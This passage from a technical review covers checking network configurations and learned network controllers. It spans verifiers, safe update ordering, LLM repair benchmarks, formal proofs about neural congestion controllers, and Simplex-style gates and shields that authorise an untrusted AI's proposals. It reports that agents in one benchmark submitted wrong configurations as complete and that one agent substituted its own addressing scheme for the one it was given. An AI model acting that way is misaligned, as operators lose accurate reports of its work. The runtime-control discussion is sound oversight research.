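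A verifier also can't check features that its model lacks. *Self-evolving network verifiers* (2026) describes coding agents that added three missing routing features to a verifier, for tens of dollars each. A second agent kept generating test cases, and Batfish or emulated routers served as the reference for the expected answers. With the stronger AI models, the verifier matched its reference on all the tests by the end of every run. This could remove one of the main obstacles to wider use of verification, but the new verifier may reproduce the reference's mistakes.

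### Why the order of updates matters

A change to several devices passes through intermediate states, and these can be unsafe even if the first and last states are safe. *Abstractions for Network Update* (Reitblatt, Foster and colleagues, 2012) gives an example with an entry switch and three switches behind it, F1, F2 and F3. The network must block remote logins from guests and unknown users but let all other traffic through.

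At first, F1 filters all guests and unknown users, while students go through F2 and staff through F3. The operator wants F2 to take over the filtering of guests, with students moving to F3. Both arrangements satisfy the policy. But if the operator turns on the filter at F2 first, it blocks students' logins. If the operator changes all the routes at the entry switch first, guests' logins pass through F2 before it has a filter. The only safe order has four steps:

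1. Move the students to F3.
2. Wait until the packets already on their way have passed F2.
3. Turn on the filter at F2.
4. Move the guests to F2.

Changing every switch at the same instant wouldn't help, because a packet already in the network could be handled by old rules at one switch and new rules at the next. Reitblatt and colleagues' general solution puts a version number on each packet. The controller first installs the new rules inside the network, where they apply only to packets with the new number. The switches at the edge then start stamping that number on arriving packets, so each packet is handled entirely by the old rules or entirely by the new ones.

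They gave a computer-checked proof that this method preserves every property of individual packets' paths that holds both before and after the update. A verifier therefore needs to check only the states before and after the update. However, switches must temporarily hold both sets of rules. *Efficient Synthesis of Network Updates* (2014) adds that the controller must wait for all packets using the old rules to leave the network before deleting those rules.

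Without version numbers, someone has to find a safe update order, if one exists. *Optimal Consistent Network Updates in Polynomial Time* (2016) notes that finding the best order is NP-hard for many properties, including freedom from loops, so no known method stays fast on every large network. According to the *Survey of Consistent Software-Defined Network Updates* (2016), industry guidance offers only rules of thumb, which don't guarantee an update without lost traffic. An AI must therefore produce a safe order as well as a final configuration, or pass the configuration to a tool that can find one.

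### Language models with a verifier in the loop

A verifier can help to write a change as well as check it, because each counterexample shows what to fix. *GraphCue for SDN Configuration Code Synthesis* (2025) describes a typical loop. A language model writes a configuration, and the verifier applies it to a test network and returns a pass or fail with a report. Software turns each failure into an instruction for the next attempt, until a configuration passes. For example, if two routers fail to connect, the next prompt includes the neighbour settings they need.

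Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair*, measured how well language models repair networks without feedback from a verifier. They built 231 faulty networks with between 20 and 754 devices. Nine models received the configurations and a list of broken properties, and each proposed a repair. Batfish then calculated the effect of each repair. The best model, GPT-5.2, fully repaired 25.5% of the networks. Many repairs fixed some faults but broke something that had worked before.

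GPT-5.2 fully repaired the most networks, but Claude 4.5 Opus repaired nearly as many (24.3%) and introduced new violations at less than half the rate. Newer models would probably do better, but the networks would still be hard to repair in one attempt because the faults affected about 50 lines in configurations that averaged 16,100 lines.

*An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control* (2025) compares results with and without a verifier when configuring a data-centre network with three layers of switches. Without the verifier, a third of the outputs had valid syntax. The verifier's feedback corrected 87.5% of the errors within five rounds, raising the share with valid syntax to about 92%. But only 77% of the verified outputs could be deployed without errors. The unrounded figure, 76.92%, matches 10 successes out of 13, so it may be based on very few cases.

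In the same experiment, none of the model's outputs were accurate when it had the verifier but no access to the network's current configuration. A counterexample can show that an interface doesn't exist, but the model still has to identify the ones that do.

Agents do better when they can try things out. In *NetConfArena*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave agents 480 configuration tasks on small emulated networks, where the agents could inspect devices, apply commands and run diagnostics. This provided live feedback, not a formal proof. The best agent, which used DeepSeek V4 Pro, produced a final network that passed every hidden test in 85.2% of tasks. This doesn't show that emulators work better than verifiers, because the tasks and models differ from those in Protogeros and colleagues' benchmark.

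Agents were unreliable judges of when they had finished. They submitted a wrong configuration as complete in between 3.3% of runs, for the best agent, and 46%, for one with a small model. In one failed run, the agent replaced the addresses it had been given with its own scheme, producing a configuration that was internally consistent but didn't match the task. An independent check is useful even for an agent that tests its own work, because the agent may test the wrong thing.

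Sometimes the checker is another language model, as in *Config But Verify! ReGeNet* (2026), where a second model reviews each configuration and sends it back for correction. This raised the scores of models without built-in reasoning by about one point, enough to match a reasoning model that worked without the reviewer. But a language model also assigned the scores, so the experiment shows only that one model's criticism can improve another's work as judged by a third, and proves nothing about the network.

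Feedback can also move errors from one kind of check to another. *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2026) tested repair loops on code that sets up cloud services, a task close to data-centre configuration. With GPT-4o, repair cut basic validation failures from 27 to 8, but policy violations rose from 9 to 14. Some outputs that would have failed the first check now reached the last one and failed there. An operator who ran only the first check would see a large improvement and miss the rise in policy violations.

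These experiments bear on the claim that authorship doesn't matter. Suppose each attempt is right with probability p, and wrong but able to pass the verifier with probability q. Otherwise the verifier rejects it and the author tries again. If every attempt has the same odds, the share of accepted configurations that are wrong is q/(p + q). With q at 1%, about 1.2% of accepted configurations are wrong if the author is right 80% of the time, and 4.8% if the author is right 20% of the time. The weaker author makes more attempts, and so has more chances to produce an error that the same verifier misses. Authorship stops mattering only when q is zero, which requires a complete specification and an accurate model of the network.

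### Load, interference and digital twins

Reachability analysis shows where packets can go, but not how many will arrive or how strong a phone's signal will be. If cell 12 goes to sleep, every route in the transport network and the core remains valid, so a packet verifier would find nothing wrong.

Part of the coverage question is still a matter of logic. The invariant might be that every place with emergency coverage must keep at least one awake cell that can serve it. Software can check this exactly, given a map of which cells serve which places. But the map is an estimate, because whether a neighbouring cell's signal reaches the bottom of the valley depends on terrain, buildings and antenna angles. The extra load on that neighbour depends on how many people turn up.

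Operators can estimate such effects with a network digital twin. They load the current configuration and recent measurements, apply the change in the model, and simulate the resulting signal strength, interference and load. As Belter and Głąbowski point out, this predicts an action's likely effects but doesn't determine whether the network should allow it. That requires a separate rule, such as one that blocks any change predicted to push a neighbour's load above 70%.

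In *Agentic AI for Ultra-Modern Networks*, Singh, Bhat and colleagues (2025) tested this combination in a simulated two-cell network. An AI produced a policy that would move users from a crowded cell to its neighbour. Just before the move, the researchers cut the neighbour's capacity to 60% of its original level, a fault absent from the AI's training data. When the policy took effect unchecked, throughput in the crowded cell rose by 21%, but the neighbour's collapsed. In the second version, a separate simulation predicted the policy's effect from current measurements, and a rule blocked the policy.

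The reported numbers don't fully explain the refusal. Singh and colleagues mention limits of 70% and 85% on the neighbour's load, but that load averaged only 58.6% in the unchecked run. The simulation may have overestimated the load, or a different limit, such as one on signal quality, may have caused the refusal. An operator would need to know which, because an inaccurate simulation and a strict limit need different fixes. A useful log would record the prediction, the limit and the measured result separately.

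The "live" network in this test was also a simulation, so the experiment can't show how far a twin's predictions differ from reality. Accurate prediction is difficult in radio planning, where statistical models of signal strength are typically off by several decibels, and three decibels is a factor of two in power. A twin that corrects itself with local measurements should do better, but it will probably be least accurate in places with few users and few measurements, like the valley around cell 12.

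An operator can measure a twin's error by comparing its forecasts with what happens after each change, then add a margin to later forecasts. Suppose the twin predicts a load of 62% and the limit is 70%. If the twin has rarely underestimated load by more than 5 percentage points, the worst likely result is 67%, and the rule allows the change. If it has often been 10 points too low, the rule should reject it. Most past forecasts come from ordinary nights and from changes the operator allowed, so the margin may be too small for an unusual change, which is when the operator most needs it.

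### What automatic execution requires

In advisory mode, a person can make up for a poor specification. *LLM-Based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* (2025) describes a system in which a language model writes a filter or routing rule and, in a separate request, turns the user's words into a formal specification. The user checks the specification, which is short enough to read, and a verifier compares the rule with it. If repeated attempts fail, the user takes over.

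When changes are applied automatically, the user no longer checks them first. If the model misreads "guest" the same way in both the specification and the rule, the two will match and the proof will succeed. At least the invariants should therefore come from a source other than the model that writes the change, and somebody should review them in advance.

The properties also have to be complete, because a verifier checks only what someone has written down. Software can help by extracting properties from a network that works. Protogeros and colleagues did this for their benchmark and obtained an average of 12,700 properties per network. An operator could require each change to preserve all of them except those it is meant to alter. This would catch side effects that no engineer thought to list, but someone still has to specify which properties should change. Blocking the infected cameras,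 for example, breaks the property that cameras can reach the core. The extracted properties would also include any mistakes already in the network.

Writing an invariant so that a program can check it exposes ambiguities that engineers normally resolve without noticing. Brown and colleagues point out that "set A of hosts should reach set B of hosts" has at least four meanings, depending on whether each set means all of its hosts or only some. Suppose A is two base-station sites and B is two emergency-call servers. If every site must reach every server, taking one server down for maintenance breaks the invariant. If at least one site must reach at least one server, the check could pass even though the other site had lost emergency calls entirely.

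An invariant can also be too strict. Brown and colleagues found that a simple requirement like "host A should reach service B" often fails for packets that the network correctly drops, such as those with forged sender addresses. An engineer can dismiss such a warning, but an automatic gate would block good changes until somebody corrected the invariant, and the operator might be tempted to switch the gate off.

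Finally, the check has to use the network's current state. *Real time Network Policy Checking Using Header Space Analysis*, by Kazemian, Chang and colleagues, identifies the time needed to collect and analyse state from the whole network as the reason earlier checkers couldn't work in real time. A central controller makes real-time checking easier because every proposed change passes through it. But even a fast check can be out of date by the time the change takes effect. Suppose software proves at 02:00 that cell 12 can sleep because its neighbour covers the area. If the neighbour fails at 02:03 and cell 12 goes to sleep at 02:05, the area loses coverage even though the proof was valid at 02:00.

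Belter and Głąbowski propose storing each accepted decision with the assumptions behind it, and monitoring those assumptions for as long as the decision depends on them. They offer an initial design and leave its experimental evaluation to future work. A simpler version would recheck the neighbour's status just before sending the order. That would prevent the accident at 02:05, but not one in which the neighbour fails at 03:00, after cell 12 has gone to sleep. To handle that later failure, the software would have to monitor the neighbour all night and wake cell 12 if the neighbour failed.

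## The view that the controller should be proved safe before it is deployed

A sleeping cell stays asleep for hours, so software has time to check the decision and keep monitoring the neighbouring cell. Other control decisions last a fraction of a second. A controller that acts twenty times a second makes 72,000 decisions an hour, and the measurements behind each one soon go out of date. A choice such as "send 3% faster" also contains no rule for a configuration verifier to analyse, and whether it is a good choice depends on the state of the network at that moment.

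Supporters of this view therefore want a single proof that covers all the controller's future decisions. After training, a neural network is a fixed function from measurements to an action, so software can analyse the function as a whole. If the analysis shows that no measurements within a given range lead to a dangerous action, nobody needs to examine the controller's individual decisions in that range.

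### Learned congestion control

Researchers often try out such proofs on congestion control, which determines how fast a sender transmits. The sender doesn't know the capacity of the path or how many others share it, so it sets its rate mainly from the receiver's acknowledgements. Transmitting too slowly wastes capacity, while transmitting too fast makes packets queue in routers along the path, which drop packets when their queues are full.

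CUBIC, the standard method on Linux, cuts the rate whenever a packet goes missing, even if a phone's move between base stations caused the loss. Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2019), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, trained a small neural network called Aurora to do better. For each short interval, Aurora receives three numbers:

- the latency gradient, which shows whether delay is rising or falling
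- the latency ratio, which is the current delay divided by the lowest delay so far
- the sending ratio, which is the number of packets sent divided by the number acknowledged

On an idle link, these are about 0, 1 and 1. From the last few intervals, the network computes an output a, which changes the sending rate x:

x_new = x_old × (1 + 0.025a) if a is zero or more

x_new = x_old / (1 − 0.025a) if a is negative

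An output of 2 raises the rate by 5%, and an output of −2 lowers it by almost as much.

Jay and colleagues trained Aurora on simulated links of 1.2 to 6 megabits per second. It also worked well on emulated links of up to 128 megabits per second. It performed poorly on links with a delay of 1 millisecond, where packet processing added noise that the simulator lacked. Each test covers one setting, and nobody can test every setting. Jay and colleagues listed safety and generalisation among the unsolved problems.

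### What the proof has to show

Dethise, Canini and Narodytska, in *Analyzing Learning-Based Networked Systems with Formal Verification*, give the usual form of a property. It has a precondition on the input x and a postcondition on the output N(x) of the network:

for every x, if pre(x) holds, then post(N(x)) holds

The precondition describes a region of states, such as "no losses and almost no queueing in the last ten intervals". The postcondition may set a bound, such as "the rate falls by no more than 1%", or a direction, such as "the rate does not fall". A solver then searches for a counterexample, an input that satisfies the precondition but violates the postcondition. If it shows that none exists, the property holds for every state in the region, including states absent from training.

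### Passing a range through a network

One way to cover a whole region is to calculate with ranges instead of single numbers. This is called interval bound propagation, and a network with two hidden neurons is enough to show how it works. The input d is the queueing delay, scaled so that 0 means an empty queue and 1 a full one. Each neuron computes a weighted sum and replaces a negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU:

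h₁ = ReLU(2d − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(3d − 1)

y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.1

The sender speeds up if y is positive and slows down if it is negative. The property is that the sender never speeds up when d is between 0.6 and 1.

Over that range, h₁ lies between 0.2 and 1, and h₂ between 0.8 and 2. Taking the largest h₁ and the smallest h₂ shows that y is at most 1 − 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.3. Since 0.3 is positive, the calculation doesn't prove the property.

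Yet the property is true. In this range y equals 0.1 − d, which is never above −0.5. The calculation was too pessimistic because h₁ is largest when d is 1 and h₂ is smallest when d is 0.6, and d can't be both at once. Splitting the range in two removes enough of the error:

| Delay d | h₁ | h₂ | Calculated range of y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.2 to 1.0 | 0.8 to 2.0 | −1.7 to 0.3 | undecided |
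| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.8 to 1.4 | −1.1 to −0.1 | proved |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.0 | 1.4 to 2.0 | −1.3 to −0.3 | proved |

The calculated range contains every output the network can produce, but it may also contain outputs the network can't produce. A proof of safety is therefore reliable, but a failed proof doesn't mean that the controller is unsafe.

The computed ranges get looser with each layer, because the calculation tracks each neuron's range separately and ignores how the neurons vary together. If every neuron in a layer subtracts one value from another, and both have ranges of width 1, the result has a computed range of width 2, even if the true difference never changes. Ten such layers could widen the range about a thousandfold. Splitting each input's range into smaller pieces helps, but nine inputs with ten pieces each produce a billion combinations.

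Exact methods avoid this looseness but can require much more computation. A ReLU neuron is either on, when it passes its sum along, or off, when it outputs zero. For any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the network reduces to a linear formula, which solvers handle well. But n neurons have up to 2ⁿ patterns, or about 280 trillion for a version of Aurora with 48 hidden neurons. The method is practical only because solvers can rule out most patterns in large groups.

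Properties that span several consecutive decisions are even harder to prove. *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) explains that a proof about t consecutive decisions needs t copies of the neural network, so the worst case grows from 2ⁿ activation patterns to 2^(t·n). For five decisions by the 48-neuron Aurora, that is about 10^72 patterns. The solver must also account for every way the computer network might respond between decisions.

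### The first proofs about learned network controllers

Eliyahu and colleagues saw that network controllers are easier to verify than most neural networks. An image classifier must recognize objects from raw pixels, which takes a large network. A congestion controller receives a few statistics that engineers chose because they matter, so its network can be small. These statistics also allow sensible preconditions, because a condition such as "delay close to its minimum" can be written as a range of numbers, unlike "a picture of a dog".

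Their tool, whiRL, searched for violations over a limited number of steps. Dethise and colleagues used exact methods on Pensieve, a learned controller with about 110,000 weights that picks the quality of the next piece of a streamed video. Others had noticed that Pensieve rarely chose one particular quality level out of its six. Dethise and colleagues proved that no input makes that level its first choice, which testing could not have established.

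The next version of whiRL could prove properties that hold however long a controller runs. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used it to prove that Aurora eventually speeds up if conditions stay excellent. They had the solver search for two consecutive steps, starting from any history, in which conditions were excellent and Aurora didn't speed up. There were none, so Aurora can fail to speed up for at most one step while conditions stay excellent. The proof took a few seconds.

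Proving the matching property for poor conditions, that Aurora eventually slows down, required checking sequences of five steps and took about 4.5 hours on a six-core desktop computer. Amir and colleagues defined poor conditions as at least two packets sent for every one acknowledged, with delay still close to its minimum. This happens where routers have very small buffers and drop packets immediately. The proof doesn't cover the more familiar kind of congestion, in which long queues build up.

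Earlier work had shown that Aurora sometimes slows down on an excellent link. Amir and colleagues used binary search to find the largest such slowdown. Knowing the limit on a fault may be enough for an operator, because a controller that wrongly slows down by 1% for one step does little harm.

DeepRM assigns processors and memory to jobs in a computing cluster. It should wait when no resources are free, but the first version of whiRL found cases in which it did not. Amir and colleagues later proved that, with a queue of identical jobs, DeepRM always ranks starting job number two above waiting, whatever the load. The counterexamples were the controller's normal behaviour, though they had looked like rare exceptions.

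### Putting the proof inside training

When a proof fails, engineers have a counterexample but no sure way to fix the controller. They can train a new one, but it may fail too. *C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024), a project now called *Canopy*, made the proof part of training instead.

Canopy builds on Orca, a controller in which CUBIC makes fine adjustments to the congestion window, the amount of data the sender may have in transit. A neural network periodically rescales this window to between a quarter and four times its size. Yang and colleagues found that random errors of up to 5% in the measured delay could make Orca leave much of a link unused. In another test, without added errors, CUBIC proposed a window above 100, but Orca repeatedly cut it to below 50 while capacity went unused.

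The performance property requires that the window not grow when recent delays are all in the top quarter of their range, and not shrink when they are all in the bottom quarter. The robustness property requires that a 5% error in the measured delay change the window by no more than 1%.

At each training step, Canopy passes the range of delays through the network and measures how much of the output range is acceptable. In the two-neuron example, the output ran from −1.7 to 0.3 and only values up to 0 were acceptable, so the controller would score 1.7/2.0, or 85%. Unlike a result of "not proved", this score shows whether the controller is getting closer to being proved safe. The score made up a quarter of the reward in the best version, and Orca's usual reward for speed and low delay made up the rest.

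| Measure | Orca | Canopy |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions fully certified for robustness | under 5% | 44% to 70% |
| Largest fall in link use with 5% measurement error | 18% | 2% |
| Training speed, in rounds per second (performance property) | 29.6 | 6.2 |

Canopy's version for the performance property fully certified 50% to 71% of decisions, depending on the links and on whether delay was high or low. On links with large buffers, it cut 95th-percentile delay by 29% to 78% compared with Orca. But it used 7.5% less capacity on real mobile links with large buffers, where it waited for queues to drain before speeding up. On links with small buffers, it used as much capacity as Orca or slightly more. Basing three quarters of the reward on the proof cut delays by a further 42% but lowered capacity use by 10%.

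These drawbacks seem modest for a controller that must be dependable. The training curves also suggest that relying on reward alone is risky. As Orca's ordinary reward rose during training, its score on the performance property fell, so the controller improved on average while moving away from behaviour that engineers would consider basic.

But Canopy's certificates guarantee less than the term suggests. Between 29% and 56% of decisions, depending on the property and the links, lacked a full certificate. Some of those decisions may still satisfy the property, because the interval method is pessimistic, but nobody knows which. Canopy also varies only the delay and holds the other inputs at their measured values, so the percentages describe decisions that came up in 22 test traces, not every state the controller could meet. Each certificate covers a single step, because a proof about sequences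 would need a model of how the network responds.

### Comparing two decisions of the same controller

Many early proofs required an engineer to name a specific state and the right action for it. This is difficult in reinforcement learning, where nobody knows the best action in advance. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, avoid the problem by comparing two copies of the controller. They give one copy a state x and the other a slightly different state x + s, then check whether the two actions differ unacceptably.

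Robustness means that a small change in any of the inputs moves the action by less than a set amount. Monotonicity means that a change in one input never moves the action in the wrong direction by more than a set tolerance. For example, a controller shouldn't give a group of users less radio capacity because their signal got worse. An engineer can write such a property without knowing the ideal allocation. The property covers every input in the chosen range.

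For controllers that pick from a list, the tool passes each forbidden pair of actions separately to several solvers, with a limit of ten minutes, and records the pair as safe, unsafe or unknown.

The most alarming violation came from CMARS, which divides radio capacity among slices (groups of users with similar needs). In a lightly loaded network, CMARS gave one slice 3 of the 30 blocks of capacity. When the inputs changed by no more than a thousandth of their range, it gave the same slice 29. Ordinary measurement noise could cause such a jump, and an attacker who learned how to trigger it could take almost all of the capacity from other users.

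The tolerance in this test was loose enough to allow a jump of 15 blocks out of 30, so a "safe" result for CMARS rules out only larger jumps. Operators who read such results also need to see the tolerance.

Zangooei and colleagues also tested a retrained Aurora that uses three intervals, and so has nine inputs. All three of its properties held when each input stayed within 70% of its range, but failed over the full range. Only one of the three solvers found the violations, while the others ran out of time.

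Seventy per cent of the range of each of nine inputs covers only 0.7⁹, or about 4%, of the possible combinations. For Pensieve, the researchers trimmed both ends of each range equally. If they did the same for Aurora, the proved region leaves out an idle link, whose latency ratio of 1 is the lowest possible value. However, the violations may be mild. With the scaling that Jay and colleagues used, the smallest reversal that counts as a violation is a change from speeding up by 0.6% to slowing down by 0.6%.

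Zangooei and colleagues compared two versions of Pensieve, with about 103,000 and 27,000 weights. Both earned nearly the same reward in training, but the solvers left about 45% fewer questions unanswered for the smaller one. An operator who plans to verify a controller should therefore try the smallest network that performs well enough.

### A decision tree as a cheaper check

Solvers that need minutes or hours can't keep up with a radio controller, and some operators will have a controller too large to prove anything about. *On AI Verification in Open RAN* (Soundrarajan, Fiandrino and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much lighter check. Its example is an xApp that divides radio capacity among three slices every 250 milliseconds and sets how each slice's capacity is shared among its users. The three slices are for fast mobile data, large numbers of connected devices, and traffic that can't tolerate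 delay.

The check is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about measurements. It uses a user's bitrate, packet count and amount of waiting data to predict which slice the user belongs to. The operator already knows the slice, but the prediction is useful because a trained controller treats each slice in a characteristic way, which leaves a pattern in the measurements. If the tree starts making wrong predictions, traffic may have drifted away from the training data, or the controller may be treating a slice in an unfamiliar way.

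Soundrarajan and colleagues tested the tree on two controllers, using data from an emulated city network. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of its predictions for a slice that were right with the share of that slice's users it identified, and has a maximum of 1. F1 was 0.81 or 0.82 for every slice with the controller trained for high bitrate, and between 0.87 and 0.99 with the one trained for low delay. The high-bitrate controller had few real samples, so the researchers added synthetic ones for a total of 10,000.

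An accuracy of 82% is good for a three-way guess but poor for an alarm. If the tree judged each user every 250 milliseconds, it would misclassify a typical user about 43 times a minute even when nothing was wrong. An operator would have to average over many guesses before reacting, which would slow the check. The experiment also measured how well the tree recognises slices, not how often it catches a harmful allocation.

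Even a perfect tree would check only for consistency with training, and Soundrarajan and colleagues say that it gives no formal guarantee. Consistency is a weaker property than safety. DeepRM favoured job number two every time, so a consistency check would have found nothing unusual. Similarly, an energy-saving controller that learned to switch off every empty cell would be acting consistently when it switched off cell 12. The check could also flag a correct decision, because an unusual response may be the right one in an emergency that the training data didn't include. The tree is best used as a lightweight warning that conditions have changed.

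### How far the proofs reach

Critics of verification point out that the proved properties are narrow. For example, a controller that always gives the same output passes every robustness and monotonicity test but is useless. Zangooei and colleagues accept this and treat the properties as safety checks on a controller that already performs well. This is reasonable because an invariant is meant to be narrow, but the operator's list of properties must be complete, as it must when verifying configurations.

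A proof is also limited to what the controller can measure. Suppose one input to an energy-saving model records whether another cell covers the area. Software could then try to prove that the model never orders a cell to sleep when that input is "no", whatever the traffic, hour or load. Like a proof about a single change, this wouldn't prevent a mistake if the record for cell 12 were wrong. If the model had no input for coverage, it couldn't distinguish cell 12 from a booster cell that can safely sleep, and engineers would discover this when they tried to write the precondition. Finding such a gap before deployment may be as useful as the proof.

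The objection about size is harder to answer. A language model with 10 billion weights is about 100,000 times larger than Pensieve. Its input is text, and nobody can write "every reasonable trouble ticket" as a range of numbers. No method described here comes close to proving how such a model will behave. Supporters can reply that the fastest control loops don't need a language model, which would be too slow for them anyway. A small, proved controller could run those loops within goals and limits set by a language-model agent. A verifier could check the configurations the agent writes, but the agent's own judgement would remain unproved.

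A proof covers only one set of weights. Retraining changes the weights, so the new version needs its own proof, even if it scores just as well. In Zangooei and colleagues' tests, some properties of Pensieve that held at one stage of training failed later. Amir and colleagues trained several copies of Aurora on the same data, and the copies earned similar rewards but went wrong under different conditions.

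The remedy is to rerun the proofs before each release. For one of Pensieve's monotonicity properties, six queries, each limited to ten minutes, take at most an hour per solver. That delay is acceptable for a controller that the operator retrains every week, but the method does not work for controllers that keep learning while they run, unless the operator freezes the weights between proofs.

Operators can also use a partial proof. If Aurora's properties hold only in the middle of its input range, the sender can use Aurora there and switch to CUBIC whenever a measurement falls outside that middle region. Engineers can use the proof to set the boundary, but they also need a monitor to check the measurements and make the switch while the network is running.

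## Checking each decision at the moment it is made

A sender that runs Aurora inside a proved region and CUBIC everywhere else follows a design that aircraft engineers have used for decades. Nobody has to trust the complicated controller, because a simpler component decides whether its output takes effect. Many practitioners want the same arrangement throughout network control, so that the AI only proposes actions and a component small enough to verify authorises them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority.

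An operator may never be able to prove how a language model will behave, but can prove a great deal about a short program that checks each of the model's outputs against a limit. The program also stays the same when the operator retrains or replaces the model.

### A trusted controller behind an untrusted one

The best-known form of this idea is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and others developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have a fast program they cannot verify and a slow one they have verified. A small verified wrapper lets the fast program rearrange a list but not add, delete or alter items. The wrapper then checks that the list is in order, which takes one pass. If the fast program finishes late or gets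 the order wrong, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the result is always correct no matter who wrote the fast program.

Control is harder to check than sorting because often nobody can tell whether a single command is correct. Sha's rule is to reject any command that might lead to instability and accept the rest without proof that they are correct. The Boeing 777 works this way. Its normal flight controller runs sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses the older, simpler control laws of the 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

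*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives the switching rule precisely. A state is admissible if it satisfies every safety constraint. It is recoverable if the trusted controller can keep the system safe from that state onward. The switch has to happen while the state is still recoverable, so the rule includes a margin for whatever could change before the next check.

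Suppose a cell with several sleeping neighbours must never exceed 90% load. The trusted controller's only available action is to wake the neighbours, which takes three minutes. Load rises by at most 5 percentage points a minute, so it could rise 15 points in that time, and the highest recoverable load is 75%. If the monitor checks once a minute, load could rise another 5 points before the next check, so the trusted controller must take over whenever the monitor reads more than 70%. Checking every ten seconds would raise that threshold to about 74% and let the AI save more energy.

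The AI also has to get control back at some point. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) includes this return in the switching logic and says the whole design's success depends on that logic. If the same threshold were used for taking control from the AI and returning it, a load hovering around 70% would wake the cells and put them back to sleep every few minutes. Using a lower threshold for the return, such as 60%, prevents most of this switching.

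Sha lists three properties that engineers must verify. Faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple component, the simple component must always run on time, and it must work correctly despite the faults the engineers have planned for. The timing requirement is easy to overlook in a RAN intelligent controller, where an xApp and its gate may share a processor. An xApp stuck in a loop could then prevent its gate from running.

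*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes an early demonstration of the protection this design can give. A computer balanced an upright pendulum while members of the audience rewrote its control software and inserted any bugs they liked. Their changes could improve the balancing but not make it worse. The same architecture introduces a new component in stages, first running it on live data with its output monitored but unused, much like an AI in advisory mode.

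Physics limits how fast a pendulum can fall, but the 5 points a minute in the example above is only an estimate of how fast a crowd can gather. Networks also don't always have an obvious safe action, as a pendulum does. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground, whose safety controller performs a fixed roll and pull. For cell 12, the equivalent is to leave it on. But when a controller divides radio capacity, no action is safe for everybody, because any capacity one group of users gains comes from another.

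### The gate as a function

Simplex watches the state of the system and changes controllers. A gate examines one proposal at a time. Bilal and colleagues define it as a function:

g(a, E, Π, I) → allow or deny

Here, a is the proposed action, E is the evidence the agent has collected, Π is the operator's policy and I is the set of invariants. For cell 12, a is the order to sleep. E might contain a traffic count of zero and a nine-day-old status record for the neighbour. Π might restrict sleep to the hours between midnight and five, and emergency coverage would be one of the invariants in I.

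The gate takes the evidence as an input, so it can deny an action because the neighbour's record is too old, even if nobody has shown the action to be harmful. This shifts the burden of proof to the agent, which has to show that the cell can sleep.

A fuller version of the gate allows an action only if all three of these hold:

- PolicyCheck(a, Π) = 1
- Verify(a, I) = 1
- Risk(a) ≤ θₖ

Risk is Bilal and colleagues' score for a change, described earlier. The threshold θₖ depends on how much authority the agent has, so the operator can set a different limit for a closed-loop agent than for one that makes occasional changes.

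In Bilal and colleagues' pseudocode, the agent may read from the network without passing this gate, but every tool that writes to the network must pass it. After a refusal, the system suggests safer alternatives and refers the case to a person. Bilal and colleagues also point out that an agent could produce empty or repeated plans forever unless the operator sets a retry limit. The pseudocode is a template that none of the studies they reviewed has tested.

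As with any verifier, the guarantee covers only the properties in the gate's model. Bilal and colleagues add that the checker may have defects and that equipment may not carry out the order properly. Stale evidence is also a risk, since a gate whose policy sets no age limit would accept the nine-day-old record.

### A shield that corrects the proposal

Refusing a proposal works badly when a controller must divide capacity every second, but a shield can correct the proposal instead. *Poster* (Basaran and Dressler, 2026), a three-page paper for the MobiCom conference, describes a shield called VeriRAN that controls how three slices share radio capacity: fast mobile data, traffic that can't tolerate delay, and AI services at the edge of the network.

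Two agents each propose a set of shares. One works from radio measurements such as signal quality, and the other from service measurements such as delay and packet loss. A fixed formula takes a weighted average of their proposals. The radio agent's weight is 0.45 in normal conditions and 0.52 when the signal is poor. The average is still only a candidate, and the shield applies these rules to it:

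- Mobile data gets at least 0.20 of the capacity, latency-critical traffic at least 0.25, and AI services at least 0.10.
- The latency-critical minimum rises to 0.40 under strain, for example when demand is high, measurements are stale, or conditions look unlike those the system knows.
- No share may change by more than 0.20 from one second to the next.

The shield clips proposals that break these limits. In worse conditions, such as a suspected attack, stale measurements or a very unfamiliar state, it discards the proposal and uses a fallback:

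new shares = 0.45 × previous shares + 0.55 × safe shares

It then rescales the shares, if necessary, so that they add up to 1. Suppose the previous shares were 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, and the safe shares, which favour latency-critical traffic, are 0.28, 0.55 and 0.17.

| Slice | Previous share | Safe share | Calculation | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile data | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.2025 + 0.1540 | 0.36 |
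| Latency-critical | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.1575 + 0.3025 | 0.46 |
| AI services | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.0900 + 0.0935 | 0.18 |

Each further second of fallback closes 55% of the remaining gap to the safe shares, so the latency-critical share would go from 0.46 to 0.51 and then 0.53. Mixing in the previous shares avoids a sudden jump for the other users.

The formula is simple enough to verify by hand. If the previous shares met the normal minimums, the latency-critical slice had at least 0.25, so one fallback step gives it at least 0.45 × 0.25 + 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.415, which is above even the raised minimum of 0.40. The same calculation gives mobile data at least 0.24 and AI services at least 0.14. These three calculations prove that the fallback always meets the minimums, whereas a proof about a neural network controller can take hours.

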